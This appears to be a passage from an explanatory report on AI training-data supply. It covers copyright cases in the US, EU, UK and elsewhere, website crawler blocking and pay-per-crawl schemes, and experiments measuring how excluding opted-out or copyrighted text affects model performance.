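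The evidence for the second step is also mixed. Aistars and colleagues list Reddit's deal with Google and Wiley's income from AI licences. Wiley is a good example because it sells rights it holds. Reddit's users own their posts, so Google is paying for access and convenience as much as for copyright. The list also includes a deal that puts LexisNexis content into the legal assistant Harvey, which looks more like retrieval than training. Another item is a grant to two nonprofit legal databases, which is not a sale.

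It is uncertain how much of this survived the appeal. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that Thomson Reuters argued harm to both Westlaw subscriptions and the emerging market for training data. In Brinsa's account of the opinion, the court relied on the fact that ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. An appeals court can uphold a decision without adopting every reason for it, so the result is more secure than the licensing argument.

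### How one licence affects the next case

If courts accept the argument, each new licence helps to prove that a market exists and weakens the defence of developers who don't pay. Tech Policy Press' *Thomson Reuters v Ross Provides Insight* concluded soon after the 2025 decision that owners who establish the value of their data could make fair use harder for generative AI developers to claim. A developer that signs with one newspaper also gives evidence to every other newspaper that wants to sue it. An engineering director at Meta saw this problem two years before Bibas ruled, and warned against licensing even a single book.

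The incentive affects what companies put into contracts. A buyer that is also a defendant would rather pay for a live feed, technical support or permission to display articles, because it can do so without conceding that training needs a licence. Sellers would prefer the announcement to include the word "training". Companies are moving towards retrieval deals for commercial reasons, but these deals also give plaintiffs less evidence.

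A developer can argue that paying for data in the past wasn't an admission that it needed permission. In a 1994 case about a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the US Supreme Court wrote that asking for permission may be a good-faith effort to avoid litigation, and doesn't show that the use was unfair. But that argument is harder to make about a market worth several hundred million dollars a year than about one request.

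The largest companies might lose less from a duty to pay than their competitors would, because they can afford archives that a university or start-up cannot and have already bought many of them. Even if the licensing argument won completely, most of the web would be unaffected. Nobody sells licences for the millions of small sites, abandoned blogs and forum threads that make up much of its text, and no developer could negotiate with all their owners. A duty to pay would protect sources that have a seller, such as newspapers, academic publishers and stock libraries, and these are the sources where Epoch's researchers expected copyright to reduce the supply.

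### Copyright outside the United States

Europe has no general fair use rule, but a 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Owners can opt out, which for online works they must do in a machine-readable way, but they cannot opt out of mining by research organisations. Most of the public web is therefore part of the supply until its owners opt out.

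The EU's AI Act builds on this rule. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. On the European Commission's form, they must list the main public datasets and the largest 10% of scraped web domains, measured by the amount of content taken. The requirement is lower for small companies. A publisher can learn from the summary whether a developer took a lot from its site, but not which articles it took.

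German courts have disagreed about how much the mining rule covers. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the nonprofit behind the big video collection, for downloading one of his pictures in 2021 to build an image dataset. The agency that displayed the picture had stated in plain English that automated downloading was forbidden. A Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION in December 2025, holding that software in 2021 could not be expected to interpret such a sentence. That reasoning gets weaker as models get better at reading, so owners may be able to opt out with an ordinary written statement.

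A month earlier, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs and could repeat them in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model, and that the mining rule covers copying for analysis but not keeping the work. OpenAI could appeal. If the reasoning stands, a developer could be liable for a work its model memorised even if training on that work was lawful.

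A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about whether a model contains copies of its training data. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty argued instead that the finished model was an unlawful copy that Stability had imported into Britain. The judge rejected this because the model did not store the photographs, and Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks. The facts of the two cases differ, since GEMA had shown that the model in its case could reproduce its lyrics. The London ruling also suggests that a developer can avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

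The British government proposed an EU-style opt-out in December 2024, but backed away from it after musicians and writers protested. Australia's government went further in October 2025: it ruled out an exception for text and data mining and asked an advisory group to consider a paid licensing system. In November 2026, Australians were still arguing over what to do instead. Japan, by contrast, has allowed copying for data analysis since 2019, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

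Developers can choose which of these countries to train in. The EU has tried to stop them from avoiding European opt-outs by training elsewhere. The preamble to the AI Act says that companies selling models in Europe should respect those opt-outs wherever they trained the models, but a preamble isn't binding by itself.

In 2025 a Hungarian court also referred some of these questions to the EU's top court, in a case between the news publisher Like Company and Google, whose chatbot had summarised an article about a plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. It asked whether training a model counts as copying, whether the mining rule covers it, and whether the company is responsible when its chatbot's answer repeats part of an article. The EU court's answers bind national courts throughout the EU.

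### Websites that turn crawlers away

A publisher can refuse to let AI developers use its text without going to court. Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit a site and follow its links. For three decades, sites have given crawlers instructions in a file called robots.txt. A site can use the file to allow Google's search crawler and ask OpenAI's to stay out, for example, but the file can't block a crawler that ignores it.

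*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, is the standard early count of web restrictions on AI training data. They examined 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training collections. In the year to spring 2024, sites accounting for more than 5% of the text in one collection, C4, had completely blocked AI crawlers. Among the largest and best-maintained sources in C4, the figure was over 28%. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4 in some way.

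The formula for the delay from a new source also works in reverse. If developers lose a share r of the stock and the largest datasets grow by a factor g each year, the shortage comes earlier by

log(1/(1 − r))/log(g)

| Share of the stock lost | How much earlier the shortage comes, at 2.4× a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 weeks |
| 28% | 4½ months |
| 45% | 8 months |

The 28% applied only to the best sources, so the second row shows what would happen if the same share of the whole web were blocked. Even the delay in the last row is small compared with the forecast's six-year range. Epoch's researchers were therefore right about how the blocks that existed when they wrote affected the volume of data.

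*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), by Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, reports that the share of reputable news sites whose robots.txt files blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to about 60% in May 2025. Among sites known for spreading false stories, the share was 9%. A developer that obeys these files therefore gets less news, and a larger share of it is unreliable unless the developer filters out the misinformation sites or pays the reputable ones for access.

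BuzzStream, a marketing software company, reported in early 2026 that 79% of the leading British and American news sites it checked blocked at least one crawler that collects training data. About 71% blocked at least one that retrieves pages to answer users' questions. Blocking retrieval supports the prices publishers ask for retrieval licences.

During an antitrust trial in May 2025, government lawyers presented a document with Google's own figures, which showed that the company had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one collection because publishers had opted out. This 50% share is far above any estimate for the web as a whole. The collection was small by pretraining standards, and Google may have chosen it for its quality, which would explain why so many of its sources had opted out. A Google executive also confirmed that the search division could still train its own AI products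 on the pages that had been opted out.

### Default blocking and payment for each page

Cloudflare, a company that protects about a fifth of all websites from attacks, made it much easier for sites to refuse AI crawlers. A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore, but Cloudflare sits between a site and its visitors, so it can block them. It offered a one-click block in 2024, and more than a million customers switched it on within a year. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites unless the owner chose to let them in. In December its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told WIRED that Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since July.

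That number is a poor measure of how much text developers lost. A crawler may request the same page many times. Many of the pages are also already in older collections that developers keep, so a block mainly withholds what a site publishes after the block starts.

Cloudflare also introduced a system called pay per crawl, in which a site's owner sets a price for each page. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the price and a web code that means "payment required". The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Alternatively, its first request can state the most it will pay. Cloudflare charges the crawler's developer and passes the money to the site.

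Such a system could in principle reach the small sites that no developer would negotiate with. An average web page holds about 1,750 tokens, by the figures Villalobos and colleagues used. At one cent a page, 10 trillion tokens would cost $57 million, and all 250 billion pages in Google's index would cost $2.5 billion. At the rate Google pays for Reddit's archive, an average page would cost 17 cents. A large developer could therefore afford a flat price of one cent, but the owner of a small site would earn only $10 from a thousand pages. The owners of better pages would presumably charge more.

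Developers will pay for pages only if they can't get them another way. TollBit, which sells a similar service and so benefits from the finding, reported that the share of AI bot visits ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. Robots.txt has little legal force in the United States. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally circumvented its robots.txt files, because a request to stay away does not control access. Early rulings in the YouTube cases suggest that the law is more likely to protect a barrier that blocks crawlers, such as Cloudflare's.

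### What models lose without restricted text

The cleanest test of opt-outs comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Dongyang Fan and colleagues at Swiss universities. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text with and without the sites that were blocking AI crawlers by January 2025. The difference was close to zero on tests of general knowledge but larger in specialised subjects. Models trained without the major biomedical publishers did worse on biomedical questions.

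Both results make sense if much of the information on the web appears on more than one site. Many sites explain how vaccines work, so a model can miss one explanation and learn from another. But the details of a clinical trial may appear only in the journal that published it. Losing a restricted source is therefore a serious loss when it holds information that nobody else has copied, and a token count doesn't measure this. The experiment with Norwegian newspapers is consistent with this explanation.

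Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre applied the same rule on a much larger scale when they trained Apertus, a model they released in September 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a site was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, the developers also removed its pages from collections made years earlier, before it had objected. This removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the text in other languages. An 8% loss would bring the shortage forward by about five weeks.

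On a set of language and common-sense tests, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5%, against 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, which was trained on about as much text. Apertus did worse than Llama on MMLU's exam-style questions. The comparison can't show whether the opt-outs caused the lower score, because the models also differed in language mix, filters and training methods. Apertus does show that a developer can respect opt-outs and still assemble a dataset as large as Llama 3's.

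A developer that wants to avoid copyright disputes altogether has to use only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The Common Pile collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, much of it computer code. At four bytes a token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, or 0.4% of the text on the indexed web. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over it would be enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters, far short of the 20 trillion in Epoch's forecast.

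To judge the quality of the text separately from its quantity, the project trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only the dataset. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on earlier openly licensed collections and on the Pile, which includes pirated books. The best model was trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages. Using only openly licensed text therefore produced a worse model than FineWeb did, even with the same number of tokens, though the gap was smaller than the difference in size between the collections would suggest.

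The project's two larger models performed about as well overall as Meta's early Llama models, but well behind Alibaba's Qwen3 model of similar size, which was trained on far more text. The project's models did well on coding and knowledge questions but poorly on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing the most sensible way to do a household job. Openly licensed text includes plenty of scientific papers, government documents and code, but few of the personal blogs and hobby sites where people describe ordinary life. Models benefit from this informal writing as well as from professionally published work.

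Retrieval can make up for some of what a model doesn't learn in training. In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 228 billion tokens of permitted text. They kept copyrighted books and news in a separate database, which the model could consult when predicting text but wasn't trained on. With the database, the model closed about 90% of the gap with one trained on the Pile. An owner who objects can have a work deleted from the database without retraining the model. The test measured how well the models predicted text from those books and articles, so it doesn't show that a database can replace training for skills such as reasoning.

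All these experiments used permissions from early 2025 or before. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and sites created since then may never have been open to them. Older collections can't replace the text missing from those sites, so the loss will grow as more of the useful text dates from after the blocks.
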